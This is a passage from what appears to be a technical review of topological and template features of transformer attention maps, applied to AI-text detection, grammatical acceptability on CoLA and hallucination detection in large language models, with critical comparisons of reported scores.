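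Nourbakhsh and colleagues also looked for small patterns in the maps whose frequency differs between human and machine text. On HC3, which contains answers from people and from ChatGPT, the most distinctive pattern made up 20.7% of the patches they examined in machine text and 9.7% in human text. On RAID, the most distinctive patterns were always more common in human text. The detector did not consistently rely on the patterns that differed most in frequency. If the differences vary this much between collections, the heavier spanning trees that Kushnareva and colleagues found for human text may not be general either.

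### Newer texts and a stronger baseline

Text from newer language models is not necessarily harder to detect than text from GPT-2 and GROVER, which are far behind current models. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) trained logistic regressions on frozen BERT to detect text from six generators in RAID. Accuracy was 95.9% for GPT-2, 98.8% for GPT-4, and lowest for Cohere's Command model, at 90.5%. The dataset for each generator had 7,500 texts, half of them written by humans.

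Blicharz and Grunwald's method is close to the frozen baseline that Kushnareva and colleagues used in 2021, which scored only 77.4% on WebText. Both train a linear classifier on [CLS] vectors, but Blicharz and Grunwald combine the vectors from all 12 layers, which gives 9,216 numbers per text. Only 45 to 62 of these numbers were enough for accuracies between 86.5% and 97.2%. The two studies used different texts, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the 2021 study took attention features from every layer of BERT and compared them with a single pooled vector. A new experiment should also compare the attention features with [CLS] vectors from all layers.

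The type of generator may matter more than its age. GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to continue text, while chat models are also trained to follow instructions. Blicharz and Grunwald found that 30% to 36% of the most consistently useful numbers came from BERT's last layer when the generator was instruction-tuned, but less than 14% when it was a base model. Detecting the two kinds of text with BERT therefore seems to depend on partly different signals. The small gap between templates and barcodes on GPT-2 and GROVER texts could be larger, or reversed, for text from chat models.

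Detection also becomes much harder when the generator is not known in advance. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained their detector on a mixture of generators and included an unseen one in the test, its accuracy fell to about 72%. Paraphrasing had a similar effect, reducing the accuracy of the detector trained on GPT-2 texts from 97.2% to 72.7%. On Beemo, an external collection with texts from several language models, accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

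Wrongly accusing a person of using AI is often worse than missing a machine-generated text, a difference that accuracy can hide. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore also measured the share of machine-generated texts the detector catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of human texts. It caught between 57% and 59% in the test with mixed generators and 15% on Beemo. Kushnareva and colleagues reported only accuracy, so it is unknown whether barcodes or templates would catch more at that rate of false accusations.

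## Judging whether sentences are acceptable

None of the main acceptability studies reports a score for template distances alone, so the evidence on what barcodes add to those distances is indirect. It consists of scores for all features combined, estimates of how much each kind of feature contributes, and one comparison between barcodes and simple statistics of the attention map.

### What CoLA tests

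Warstadt and colleagues collected the CoLA sentences from 23 linguistics publications. The unacceptable ones contain errors of word form ("Maryann should leaving"), structure ("What did Bill buy potatoes and?") or meaning ("Kim persuaded it to rain"). The collection excludes sentences that only break rules taught at school, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition.

Linguists usually construct their examples to isolate one point of grammar, so an unacceptable sentence can differ from an acceptable one by a single word. "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. Sentence length is of little use in predicting acceptability. AlMarri trained one classifier on the number of tokens and another on word count, character count and average word length. Both labelled every test sentence acceptable, which gives an MCC of 0.

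Seventeen of the publications supply the 8,551 training sentences and an in-domain development set of 527. The other six supply an out-of-domain development set of 516, which tests whether a classifier can handle sentences from publications it has not seen. The labels for the two test sets are private, so most studies report scores on the development sets. Some studies use the in-domain set to choose their settings, which makes their in-domain scores somewhat optimistic.

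Linguists do not fully agree with the labels either. A majority vote of five doctoral students who judged 200 of the sentences matched 87% of the labels, for an MCC of 0.713. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two points of the disagreement to errors in reading the source files, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect. The best in-domain scores for attention features, 0.725 and 0.726, are slightly higher than the students' score. These scores come from a different set of sentences, but they suggest there is little room for in-domain improvement.

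### All features together

Cherniavskii and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CoLA, computed features from its attention maps and trained a linear classifier on them. In domain, BERT itself had an MCC of 0.580. A classifier using only H0 means reached 0.635, and one using barcodes, threshold counts and template distances together reached 0.725. Out of domain, the three scores were much closer, at 0.536, 0.542 and 0.565.

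The H0 mean therefore achieves 0.055 of the 0.145 in-domain gain. The other 0.090 could come from the templates, the counts or the rest of the barcode. The H0 mean may add nothing beyond the templates, because template distances alone might have scored 0.635 or more. On the text detection data, template distances did slightly better than all barcode features together.

Three later studies ran similar experiments. The table gives the MCC on CoLA for each study's fine-tuned BERT and for the classifiers trained on its attention maps:

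| Study | Attention features | In domain: BERT | In domain: features | Out of domain: BERT | Out of domain: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherniavskii and colleagues | H0 mean | 0.580 | 0.635 | 0.536 | 0.542 |
| Cherniavskii and colleagues | All three groups | 0.580 | 0.725 | 0.536 | 0.565 |
| Proskurina and colleagues | All three groups | 0.634 | 0.649 | 0.561 | 0.548 |
| Proskurina and colleagues | The same, plus chordality and matching number | 0.634 | 0.726 | 0.561 | 0.556 |
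| *QFrCoLA* | Method of Cherniavskii and colleagues | 0.639 | 0.633 | 0.544 | 0.532 |
| AlMarri | H0 barcodes | 0.599 | 0.585 | 0.545 | 0.438 |
| AlMarri | Simple statistics | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.545 | 0.508 |

Other researchers used nearly the same features but found no in-domain gain as large as the one from 2022. Proskurina and colleagues found a gain of 0.015, and *QFrCoLA*, which averages ten training runs, found a loss of 0.006. Part of the difference is in the baseline, since BERT scored about 0.64 in both later studies but 0.580 in the first. The ten BERT runs in *QFrCoLA* had a standard deviation of 0.030, so 0.580 is a rather low result, although different training settings may also explain it.

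Only the 2022 study found that attention features beat BERT out of domain. Its gain of 0.029 could easily be chance. When AlMarri compared two classifiers on about 500 sentences, the 95% interval for their difference in MCC extended about 0.07 in each direction.

The performance of every attention classifier in the table also drops more than BERT's when the sentences come from new publications. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, these classifiers may partly learn which constructions the 17 training publications contain and how their authors judge them.

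*QFrCoLA* extends the comparison to seven other languages, again with ten runs each. On the test sets, average MCC rose slightly in Swedish (from 0.467 to 0.475), Russian (0.379 to 0.382) and Chinese (0.482 to 0.502), and fell in Italian (0.446 to 0.422). Norwegian had the clearest gain, from 0.560 to 0.589, with a standard deviation of 0.009 between runs. The Norwegian collection has 116,195 training sentences, about 14 times as many as CoLA, so a classifier with this many features may need more data than CoLA provides. But these results also combine all features, so the Norwegian gain might come entirely from templates.

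The results would have looked better measured by accuracy than by MCC. In Italian, where about 84% of the test sentences are acceptable, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.6% even though MCC fell.

### Chordality and the matching number

Proskurina and colleagues come closest to measuring added value, but only for two new graph features, chordality and the matching number, and not for barcodes. They trained one classifier on the three established groups of features (templates, barcodes and counts) and another on those groups plus the two new features. The difference in their performance shows what the new features add to the three groups combined.

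They tested BERT and the larger model RoBERTa in English and Russian, with and without fine-tuning. The table gives the changes in MCC when the two features join:

| | Fine-tuned, in domain | Fine-tuned, out of domain | Not fine-tuned, in domain | Not fine-tuned, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | +0.077 | +0.008 | +0.059 | +0.034 |
| English RoBERTa | +0.015 | −0.016 | +0.061 | +0.012 |
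| Russian BERT | +0.038 | −0.007 | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Russian RoBERTa | +0.013 | −0.026 | +0.017 | +0.015 |

For models without fine-tuning, all eight scores improve. Each out-of-domain gain is small compared with the sampling error, and the gains are not fully independent because the two models for each language are tested on the same sentences. Still, the consistent improvement is some evidence that the features carry new information. For fine-tuned models, the in-domain scores improve but three of the four out-of-domain scores fall. The out-of-domain results are more trustworthy because Proskurina and colleagues chose the penalty strength and the number of inputs from 60 combinations to maximise the in-domain score.

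Results were similar on the private out-of-domain test set. The classifier with all the features scored 0.469, lower than the 0.509 of the fine-tuned BERT it was built on. With RoBERTa, the classifier scored higher than the fine-tuned model, 0.616 to 0.608.

Models without fine-tuning also give a cleaner test of what attention maps contain. Fine-tuned BERT has already been fitted to the labels of the training sentences, so its attention may separate those sentences more sharply than new ones, and the linear classifier would then learn from maps that are unusually easy to sort. Without fine-tuning, the three established groups of features scored 0.484 in domain and 0.335 out of domain for English BERT, so the maps contain information about acceptability before BERT is trained on any labels.

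The matching number may work better than these results suggest. Proskurina and colleagues compute it with a greedy algorithm, which adds edges one by one without reconsidering earlier choices, so it can miss the largest matching. In the four-token chain, it could choose the middle edge first. Both other edges share a token with that edge, so the algorithm would return 1 instead of 2, the same value as for the star.

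Proskurina and colleagues also count how many errors of each type their extended classifier catches. For English BERT, averaged over the two development sets, the extended classifier caught 73.0% of sentences with syntactic errors, compared with 55.6% for fine-tuned BERT. For errors of word form, the figures were 82.5% and 69.4%. But the extended classifier accepted only 84.5% of the acceptable sentences, while fine-tuned BERT accepted 94.3%. A classifier that rejects more sentences will catch more errors of every type, so these gains don't show that attention features are especially sensitive to syntax. Lowering the threshold at which BERT rejects a sentence might have a similar effect.

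### Which features the classifiers rely on

Cherniavskii and colleagues also estimated which features their classifier uses. They first applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated features with a smaller number of uncorrelated weighted sums, called components. The first component varies most across sentences, the second varies most among the sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

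They then measured the importance of each component with Shapley values. This method from game theory divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much each input changes the prediction over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For a linear classifier with independent inputs, the value for component *k* on one sentence is

$$\phi_k=w_k\,(z_k-\bar z_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the classifier's weight, $z_k$ the component's value for that sentence and $\bar z_k$ its average. A component is important if it has a large weight and varies a lot between sentences. The leading components, described by the features that dominate them, had these scores:

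| Features that dominate the component | Importance |
|---|---|
| Edges, average degree and connected components | 3.179 |
| Cycles | 0.601 |
| Most templates | 0.442 |
| [CLS] and next-token templates | 0.278 |
| Sentence length | 0.274 |

The first component alone, which gives the classifier just one number per sentence, reached an MCC of 0.609 in domain, higher than BERT's 0.580, and 0.482 out of domain, lower than BERT's 0.536. Fine-tuning may change attention in many heads at once in a way that tracks BERT's own prediction, which would explain how one number can contain so much of the signal.

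Much of this component does not depend on topology, because the number of edges and the average degree mainly reflect how widely attention spreads. Only the number of connected components is topological, and counting them does not require a barcode.

The templates' low scores do not show that they are dispensable, or that they would do badly alone. A feature's importance in a combined classifier can be quite different from its value alone. Sentence length, for example, scores 0.274 here, almost as much as the [CLS] and next-token templates, although AlMarri's classifiers that used only length could not separate the classes at all. Length probably helps by correcting other features that grow with the number of tokens.

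The opposite error, in which a redundant feature looks important, is also possible. Suppose that an H0 mean and a template distance are almost perfectly correlated across sentences and predict the label equally well. If both are on the same scale, principal component analysis merges them into one component, to which they contribute equally. Both then appear important, although removing either one would barely affect performance. The weights of a single classifier therefore do not show whether a feature adds anything to the others.

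Proskurina and colleagues make the most specific claim in this literature about templates and topology. They multiplied each feature's value by its weight to see what drove individual predictions for Russian BERT. They conclude that template distances help with word-level errors such as spelling, punctuation and agreement, while threshold counts and barcodes contribute equally to more complicated grammar. If this were right, the two kinds of feature would complement each other.

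The evidence for this claim is weak. Proskurina and colleagues also used principal components, and the threshold counts overlap with the H0 barcode, so the two groups would tend to receive similar importance for this reason alone. Only one of their three published examples fits the pattern, a sentence with a syntactic error for which the most important feature was a cycle count. The most important feature was also a cycle count for a sentence with errors of word form, and it was the distance to the [CLS] template for a sentence with an error of meaning. Three examples cannot refute a general tendency, but a better test would be to retrain the classifier without each group and count how many errors of each type it misses.

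Another of their observations suggests more concretely why templates might not be enough. In acceptable sentences, attention tends to concentrate on one token, usually the main verb. In unacceptable sentences, the weights are more even, and the graphs have more connected components at the lowest and highest thresholds. No template marks the verb, but template distances still reflect part of this change because they depend on how concentrated the attention is. The H0 barcode may reflect it more closely. The average of the largest weight in each row would probably capture the same change without a graph.

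### Predicting when BERT is wrong

Kostenok and colleagues used the same kinds of features for a different purpose. They kept a fine-tuned BERT fixed and trained a small neural network to estimate, from its attention maps, how far each acceptability judgement could be trusted. The network produces a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If BERT gives the correct label the probability *p*, the network minimises

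$$-\log\big(cp+(1-c)\big)-\lambda\log c$$

Lowering *c* replaces part of BERT's probability with the correct answer, which reduces the first term, but the second term penalizes low confidence. The network therefore learns to lower *c* mainly where BERT is likely to be wrong.

To score a method, Kostenok and colleagues remove the least confident predictions step by step and plot the accuracy of the rest. The score is the area between this curve and the original accuracy, so a higher score means that the errors were concentrated among the uncertain predictions:

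| Method | English | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.073 |
| Distance of the sentence's internal vector from the training data | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Features of single attention maps | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| The same, plus cross-barcodes | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

The features of single attention maps perform only slightly better than the distance between internal vectors. Kostenok and colleagues don't report separate scores for the three groups of these features, which are graph counts, barcodes and template distances. Most of the improvement comes from cross-barcodes, which compare two heads on the same sentence. This is a gain for topology, but the baseline is a small selection of single-map features that does not include all template distances. A simple difference between two attention maps might also produce some of the improvement.

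The choice of heads makes the cross-barcode result less certain. Kostenok and colleagues report scores for 36 pairs of heads for English. Only nine beat the 0.087 scored without cross-barcodes, and the best reaches 0.096. They build their final method from the best pairs. They list a training set and a test set of 527 sentences but no validation set, so they probably chose the pairs by their test scores.

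Selection also makes it hard to tell which heads matter. Selecting individual features by their Shapley values gave an English score of 0.087, compared with 0.079 when each feature was averaged over all heads. As an example, the paper reports the importance of the number of vertices in each head's graph and finds that the last layer matters most. If every token is a vertex, however, this number is the same in all 144 heads, and the ranking would only reflect how the network happened to divide its weights among identical inputs. The ranking would be informative only if the vertex count leaves out tokens without edges.

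The method is also slow. Computing the features takes about 20 seconds per sentence, even with a graphics processor.

### Barcodes against simple statistics

In the most recent study, AlMarri tested whether H0 barcodes do better than statistics that require no graph. AlMarri fine-tuned BERT for one pass through the CoLA training data. Removing duplicates and sentences with conflicting labels left 521 in-domain and 497 out-of-domain sentences. One logistic regression used the 1,440 H0 features and the other used the 576 simple statistics.

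The simple statistics did better than the barcodes on both sets. Their MCC was 0.639 in domain, compared with 0.585 for the barcodes, and 0.508 out of domain, compared with 0.438. They classified about 12 more sentences correctly in domain and about 15 more out of domain.

The out-of-domain difference of −0.070 has a 95% interval from −0.140 to 0.001, which barely includes zero. When AlMarri repeated the comparison without two sentences whose text or label differed between two versions of the annotations, the interval ran from −0.148 to −0.002, which excludes zero. The evidence for a difference is fragile because it depends on those two sentences, but both intervals make a substantial advantage for the barcodes unlikely in this setting.

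Only one of the four statistics per head, the average weight on the diagonal, is a template score. The comparison includes no score for attention to the previous or next token, [CLS], [SEP] or punctuation, so it shows how barcodes compare with easily computed summaries of the map but gives little evidence about how they compare with templates.

Such statistics may compete with barcodes because, in heads that focus each token's attention on one target, the largest weight in each row mostly determines the H0 sum. AlMarri does not test this explanation, and he mentions the number of features and the untuned penalty as other possible causes.

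His barcodes also did worse than those of Cherniavskii and colleagues, who obtained 0.542 out of domain from the H0 mean alone. The mean is one of AlMarri's ten features, so his larger set should be able to do at least as well if the maps and barcodes are comparable. The extra features may have caused overfitting, or averaging the two attention directions may have removed useful information. The two studies also used different fine-tuned models. AlMarri's result is therefore evidence against this particular set of H0 features, and a smaller set with a tuned penalty might do better.

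One publication supplies 210 of the 497 out-of-domain sentences, and BERT's MCC ranges from 0.104 to 0.711 across the six publications. If the scores for barcodes and statistics vary as much, the result could depend heavily on which publications are in the set. AlMarri's records contain only overall scores and intervals for these features, not their predictions for each sentence, so he could not check this or count how often the barcodes were right where the statistics were wrong.

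## Hallucination detection and attention to the first token in large language models

Most of the experiments so far used BERT. Current language models are GPT-style models, also called decoders, which write text one token at a time. Their tokens never attend to later tokens, so the next-token template can never match their attention maps. They also have no [CLS] or [SEP] token, but many of their heads send most of their attention to the first token, regardless of the text. A template for the first token marks the same column of the attention map as the [CLS] template does in BERT, so the earlier results about [CLS] heads apply to it too.

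Researchers have mainly used the topology of decoder attention maps to detect hallucinations, which are answers that are false or unsupported by the prompt. The question is whether barcodes detect hallucinations better than the amount of attention on the first token does.

### How much attention the first token receives

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt. Older models behave similarly. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports 52% for GPT-2 Medium, where the first token received the largest weight in 76% of pairs of head and attending token. Many models begin every text with a special marker, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that an ordinary first token can also become an attention sink.

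Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks stop a deep model from mixing its token vectors until they become too similar. The first token tends to have a small value vector, so attending to it changes little. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much more if the marker at the start had been removed. They also describe a head that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. Clark and colleagues explained attention to [SEP] in BERT in much the same way, so attention to the first token could also carry information about the text.

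When every later token puts more than half of its weight on the first token, the H0 sum is *n* minus the first-token template mass and the H1 barcode is empty. An average weight of 80% on the first token limits how many rows can break this condition but doesn't rule them out. If a share *f* of all rows falls below one half, the average can be at most 1 − *f*/2, so an average of 80% means that *f* is at most 40%. GPT-2 Medium's average of 52% allows *f* to be as high as 96%.

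The condition probably holds in only some heads. *Surgery* (2026) shows a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, but they count any head whose average attention to the first token reaches 0.3. Sinks measured this way also become less common as texts get longer, especially with a stricter threshold.

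A dominant sink can keep other structure from showing up in the barcode. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) gave models such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 written descriptions of graphs. Some middle-layer heads linked tokens that described edges from the same node, but the sink still took most of the attention. If the sink takes more than half of every token's attention, the pattern of these other links has no effect on the H0 or H1 barcode. Deleting the first token and rescaling the rows would expose the pattern, but the detectors described below keep the first token in the graph.

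### The divergence between prompt and response

The best-known topological detector for decoders is TOHA, from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, by Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues. They designed it for answers that should rely on a passage in the prompt. For each head, TOHA computes MTopDiv, the prompt–response score described earlier. MTopDiv sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero, so the prompt acts as a single point, and the H0 bars add up to the length of the shortest forest that attaches every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. Dividing this total by the number of response tokens gives a value between 0 and 1, which is 0 only if every link in the forest has attention weight 1.

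In a small example, tokens 1 to 3 are the prompt and tokens 4 and 5 are the response. Token 4 puts 0.7 of its attention on token 1, 0.2 on token 3 and 0.1 on itself. Token 5 puts 0.6 on token 4, 0.3 on token 1 and 0.1 on itself. Token 4 joins the prompt at distance 0.3, and token 5 joins token 4 at distance 0.4. MTopDiv is the sum of these two distances, 0.7, or 0.35 per response token.

TOHA uses a small set of labelled answers, 100 in the main experiments, to choose heads rather than to train a classifier. It ranks the heads by how much higher their average score per response token is for hallucinated answers than for grounded ones. It then averages the scores of the top *N* heads, using the *N* from 1 to 10 that best separates the two kinds of labelled answer.

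Bazarova and colleagues tested TOHA on three question-answering datasets (CoQA, SQuAD and MS MARCO) and two summarisation datasets (XSum and CNN/DM). The table gives AUROC, here the probability that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a grounded one:

| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | MS MARCO | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
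| Llama-2-13B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.87 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | – | 0.69 | – |

TOHA had the best average rank among nine methods, but its scores on CoQA and SQuAD are much higher than on the other datasets. The way the researchers labelled those two datasets may partly explain the gap. They counted an answer as grounded if it matched the reference answer exactly, and as a possible hallucination if it had little overlap with the reference. They apparently excluded answers in between. SQuAD's reference answers are phrases copied from the passage, so an attention head that tracks copying would do well. Longer answers are also harder for every method, since the hallucinated part may be only a few words.

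### Whether the divergence reduces to first-token attention

MTopDiv uses the shortest way to attach the response to the prompt. Linking every response token to the first token is one way to do this, so MTopDiv cannot exceed the sum, over response tokens, of one minus the attention to the first token. As shown earlier, the two are equal if every response token puts more than half of its attention on the first token. Prompt tokens need not meet this condition, because MTopDiv ignores the links between them.

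A tighter limit comes from each response token's largest weight on any earlier token, $r_i$. Linking every response token to the token it attends to most also attaches the response to the prompt, because each link leads further back in the text. Hence

$$\text{MTopDiv}\;\le\;\sum_{i\in R}(1-r_i)\;\le\;\sum_{i\in R}(1-a_{i1})$$

where *R* is the set of response tokens. The first two quantities are equal whenever every $r_i$ is above one half, even if the tokens attend to different targets. In the five-token example, both are 0.7, while the sum based on the first token is 1.0. For a response of a single token, MTopDiv is always exactly $1-r_i$, and no graph is needed.

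The reduction to first-token attention does not fit the heads that TOHA selects. If it held for all answers, more attention to the first token would mean a lower score, but Bazarova and colleagues report that in these heads, hallucinated answers often attend strongly to the first token and still have higher scores. Many of the heads are copying heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current pattern, or to the first token when there is none.

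An invented example shows how this can happen. Each token in a grounded answer might put 0.9 of its attention on the word it copies and 0.05 on the first token, while each token in a hallucinated answer might put 0.6 on the first token and spread the rest. MTopDiv per token is then 0.1 for the grounded answer and 0.4 for the hallucinated one. The reduction holds only for the hallucinated answer, but subtracting the largest weight in each row from 1 gives the same score as MTopDiv for both answers.

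Bazarova and colleagues also compared MTopDiv directly with first-token attention. They trained a regularised classifier on each type of feature, using all heads, with these AUROC scores:

| Features | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Whole-map barcodes and simple graph features | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
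| Attention entropy | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| MTopDiv | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

MTopDiv scores 0.13 to 0.37 higher than first-token attention. The table has no error estimates, and it includes a score of 0.38, which is worse than guessing and suggests that some of the numbers are unreliable. Even so, a lead this large and consistent is good evidence that MTopDiv contains information that first-token attention lacks.

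But barcodes of the whole map scored only slightly higher than first-token attention, so the advantage seems to come from separating the prompt from the response. When Bazarova and colleagues replaced MTopDiv in TOHA with the length of the whole graph's spanning tree, AUROC on CoQA fell from 0.90 to 0.75 for Mistral-7B and from 0.89 to 0.60 for Llama-2-7B.

Separating the prompt from the response is also not enough to match MTopDiv. The "lookback ratio", a simpler feature, compares a token's average attention to the prompt with its average attention to the response. With the same head selection and Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.76 on CoQA, against 0.90 for MTopDiv. But averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a single strong link, which the largest weight in a row of the attention matrix would preserve. None of the published comparisons includes that weight, so it is unclear whether MTopDiv's advantage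 requires a spanning tree.

### SinkProbe

A detector called SinkProbe works from the opposite idea, that sinks themselves carry the signal. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) describe it in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. A token's sink score is the average weight it receives from itself and all later tokens. With positions counted from 1 to *n*,

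$$s_i=\frac{1}{n-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{n}a_{ui}$$

For the first token, this score equals the first-token template mass divided by *n*. SinkProbe sorts the scores in each head and passes the largest *k* to a logistic regression, without recording which tokens they belong to. It therefore extends the first-token template to any token that attracts attention.

Under this definition, tokens near the end of a text can score highly as sinks because they attend strongly to themselves. The last token, for example, receives attention only from itself, so its sink score is its self-attention weight. Binkowski and colleagues found that the highest-ranked sink is almost always in the prompt, while lower-ranked ones are often in the answer. Some of those may be late tokens with high self-attention, which are not usually considered sinks.

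The comparison covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of factual questions, reading comprehension and mathematics. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, except on the mathematics dataset GSM8K, where a program checked them. SinkProbe, MTopDiv and the other trained methods used the same kind of logistic regression and the same five-fold cross-validation. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and MTopDiv had the highest in two, both with Phi-3.5.

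SinkProbe's lead over MTopDiv is small, about 0.012 on average. It is largest on UMWP, a set of mathematics problems, some of them unanswerable, and falls to about 0.008 without that dataset. The comparison also slightly favours SinkProbe, because Binkowski and colleagues tried nine values of *k*, from 1 to 100, and reported the best for each combination, while MTopDiv has one number per head and no such setting. However, SinkProbe was close to its best with fewer than ten scores per head. Its performance rose noticeably between *k* = 2 and *k* = 5, so attention to the first token seems to be only part of the signal.

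These results do not necessarily contradict TOHA's experiments, where MTopDiv had a much larger lead over first-token attention. SinkProbe uses several sinks per head. Also, MTopDiv was designed for prompts that include a passage from which an answer could be copied, and most of SinkProbe's datasets provide no such passage.

Binkowski and colleagues also argue that earlier detectors depend on sinks. The dependence is exact for their own 2025 method, which uses eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how a graph is connected. A decoder's attention map is triangular, so the eigenvalues are the Laplacian's diagonal entries, each equal to a token's sink score minus its self-attention. They find no such equation for the lookback ratio, which they link to sinks only through the fact that each row of the attention map sums to 1. For MTopDiv, they observe that sinks have short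 distances to other tokens and are therefore likely to appear in the spanning tree. The inequality above shows more precisely that MTopDiv must be low when attention to the first token is strong, but need not be high when that attention is weak.

They did not train a classifier on sink scores and MTopDiv together, so their experiment does not show whether MTopDiv has added value.

*CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a detector for errors in computer code, comes closer to mixing the two kinds of feature. It uses divergences like MTopDiv from prompt to response and back, for both components and loops. It also uses the average self-attention of the prompt and of the response, which is a current-token template mass divided by length. On code by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, its AUROC was 0.864 on the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 0.817 for the Laplacian eigenvalues and less than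 0.6 for prompt or response length. By the identity above, those eigenvalues contain sink information, so this is some evidence in favour of topology. But the main comparison does not separate the effect of the divergences from that of self-attention, and CodeTD's boosted decision trees can also combine features in ways that a linear classifier cannot.

### Loops across layers

A head that attends only to the first token has a star-shaped graph, which has no loops. Loops could therefore carry information that scores of attention to the first token lack. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) tracks loops from layer to layer. It averages the maps of all heads in a layer and keeps the largest 10% of the weights as edges. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, it inserts a graph with the edges of both. Zigzag persistence, which allows edges to disappear as well as appear, then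 records the range of layers over which each loop lasts. HalluZig removes loops that last fewer than five layers and passes a summary of the rest to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

Samaga and colleagues expected loops in factual answers to last for many layers and hallucinations to produce many short-lived loops. Their main experiments do not directly test the prediction about hallucinations because they discard the shortest-lived loops.

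The main tables give the best of several runs. The averages over five runs are lower, as this table shows for "persistence images", which turn the barcode into a small heat map and usually scored highest:

| Dataset and model | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, five-run mean | Best attention baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7B | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.723 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 0.826 | 0.789 | 0.682 |
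| FAVA, Vicuna-7B | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.717 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.694 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.581 |

The only attention baseline on FAVA, a collection of generated encyclopedia passages, is the average logarithm of the self-attention weights, which requires no training. HalluZig is trained on labelled examples, so part of its lead may come from that training. The baselines on the two question datasets, NQ-Open and TruthfulQA, are stronger because they include classifiers trained on eigenvalues. Against these baselines, HalluZig's mean is lower on NQ-Open and higher on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result is uncertain because one of the two classes had only 91 answers in one of the datasets.

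Samaga and colleagues did not compare HalluZig with first-token attention, text length or sink scores themselves. Length is a particular concern on FAVA because each label covers a whole passage, and a longer passage has more room for an error. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so a heat map of the loops can reveal the passage's length.

The loops in HalluZig may also have less to do with topology than they seem to. The method uses plain graphs, in which triangles are not filled in, so a star-shaped map does have loops once other edges join the star. A text of 100 tokens has 5,050 possible weights. The top 10% is 505 edges, and the star needs only 99. If every token's link to the first token is retained in every layer, any other edge closes a triangle with the first token, and that loop lasts exactly as long as the edge does. The zigzag barcode then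 lists how many consecutive layers each such edge stays in the graph, which one can count without persistent homology.

Sinks receive so much attention that this condition may often hold, except in early layers, where sinks are weaker. The remaining information is about how attention changes between layers, which neither the templates nor sink scores describe. In an ablation, HalluZig clearly outperformed barcodes computed separately for each layer. This suggests that changes between layers matter, but edge lifetimes might capture them equally well.

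The threshold determines whether decoder maps contain loops. *What are you sinking?* found none in its graphs from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, but an average of 19.69 in the early layers of XLM-RoBERTa, whose tokens attend in both directions. The Llama graphs had an average of 26 separate components for sentences of 6 to 50 tokens, so they must have had few edges. We can therefore infer little about the shape of the full map from the absence of loops.

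### Entropy as a substitute for curvature

In September 2026, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues proposed a faster substitute for another graph measure, Forman–Ricci curvature, in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*. This curvature is low for edges that act as bottlenecks for information. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the heads they examined had lower average curvature for hallucinated answers. Computing the curvature of every edge is slow, so their classifier uses attention entropy instead. They chose entropy because evenly spread attention maximises it and minimises the part of the curvature formula that is slow to compute. This does not show that the two are closely related when attention is less even, and Jalilifard and colleagues did not test whether the full curvature would predict hallucinations better.

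Their other main feature, "outgoingness", adds up the attention that two linked tokens send to other tokens. Since each row of the attention map sums to 1, outgoingness equals 2 minus the two tokens' self-attention weights. The classifier therefore relies on self-attention and entropy, neither of which requires a graph. It still beat the Laplacian eigenvalues in 15 of 16 comparisons, and its AUROC was 2.9 points higher on average across all 16. Adding entropy to outgoingness improved the score every time, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their features cannot distinguish harmful bottlenecks from ordinary attention sinks.

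## Which heads carry the topological signal

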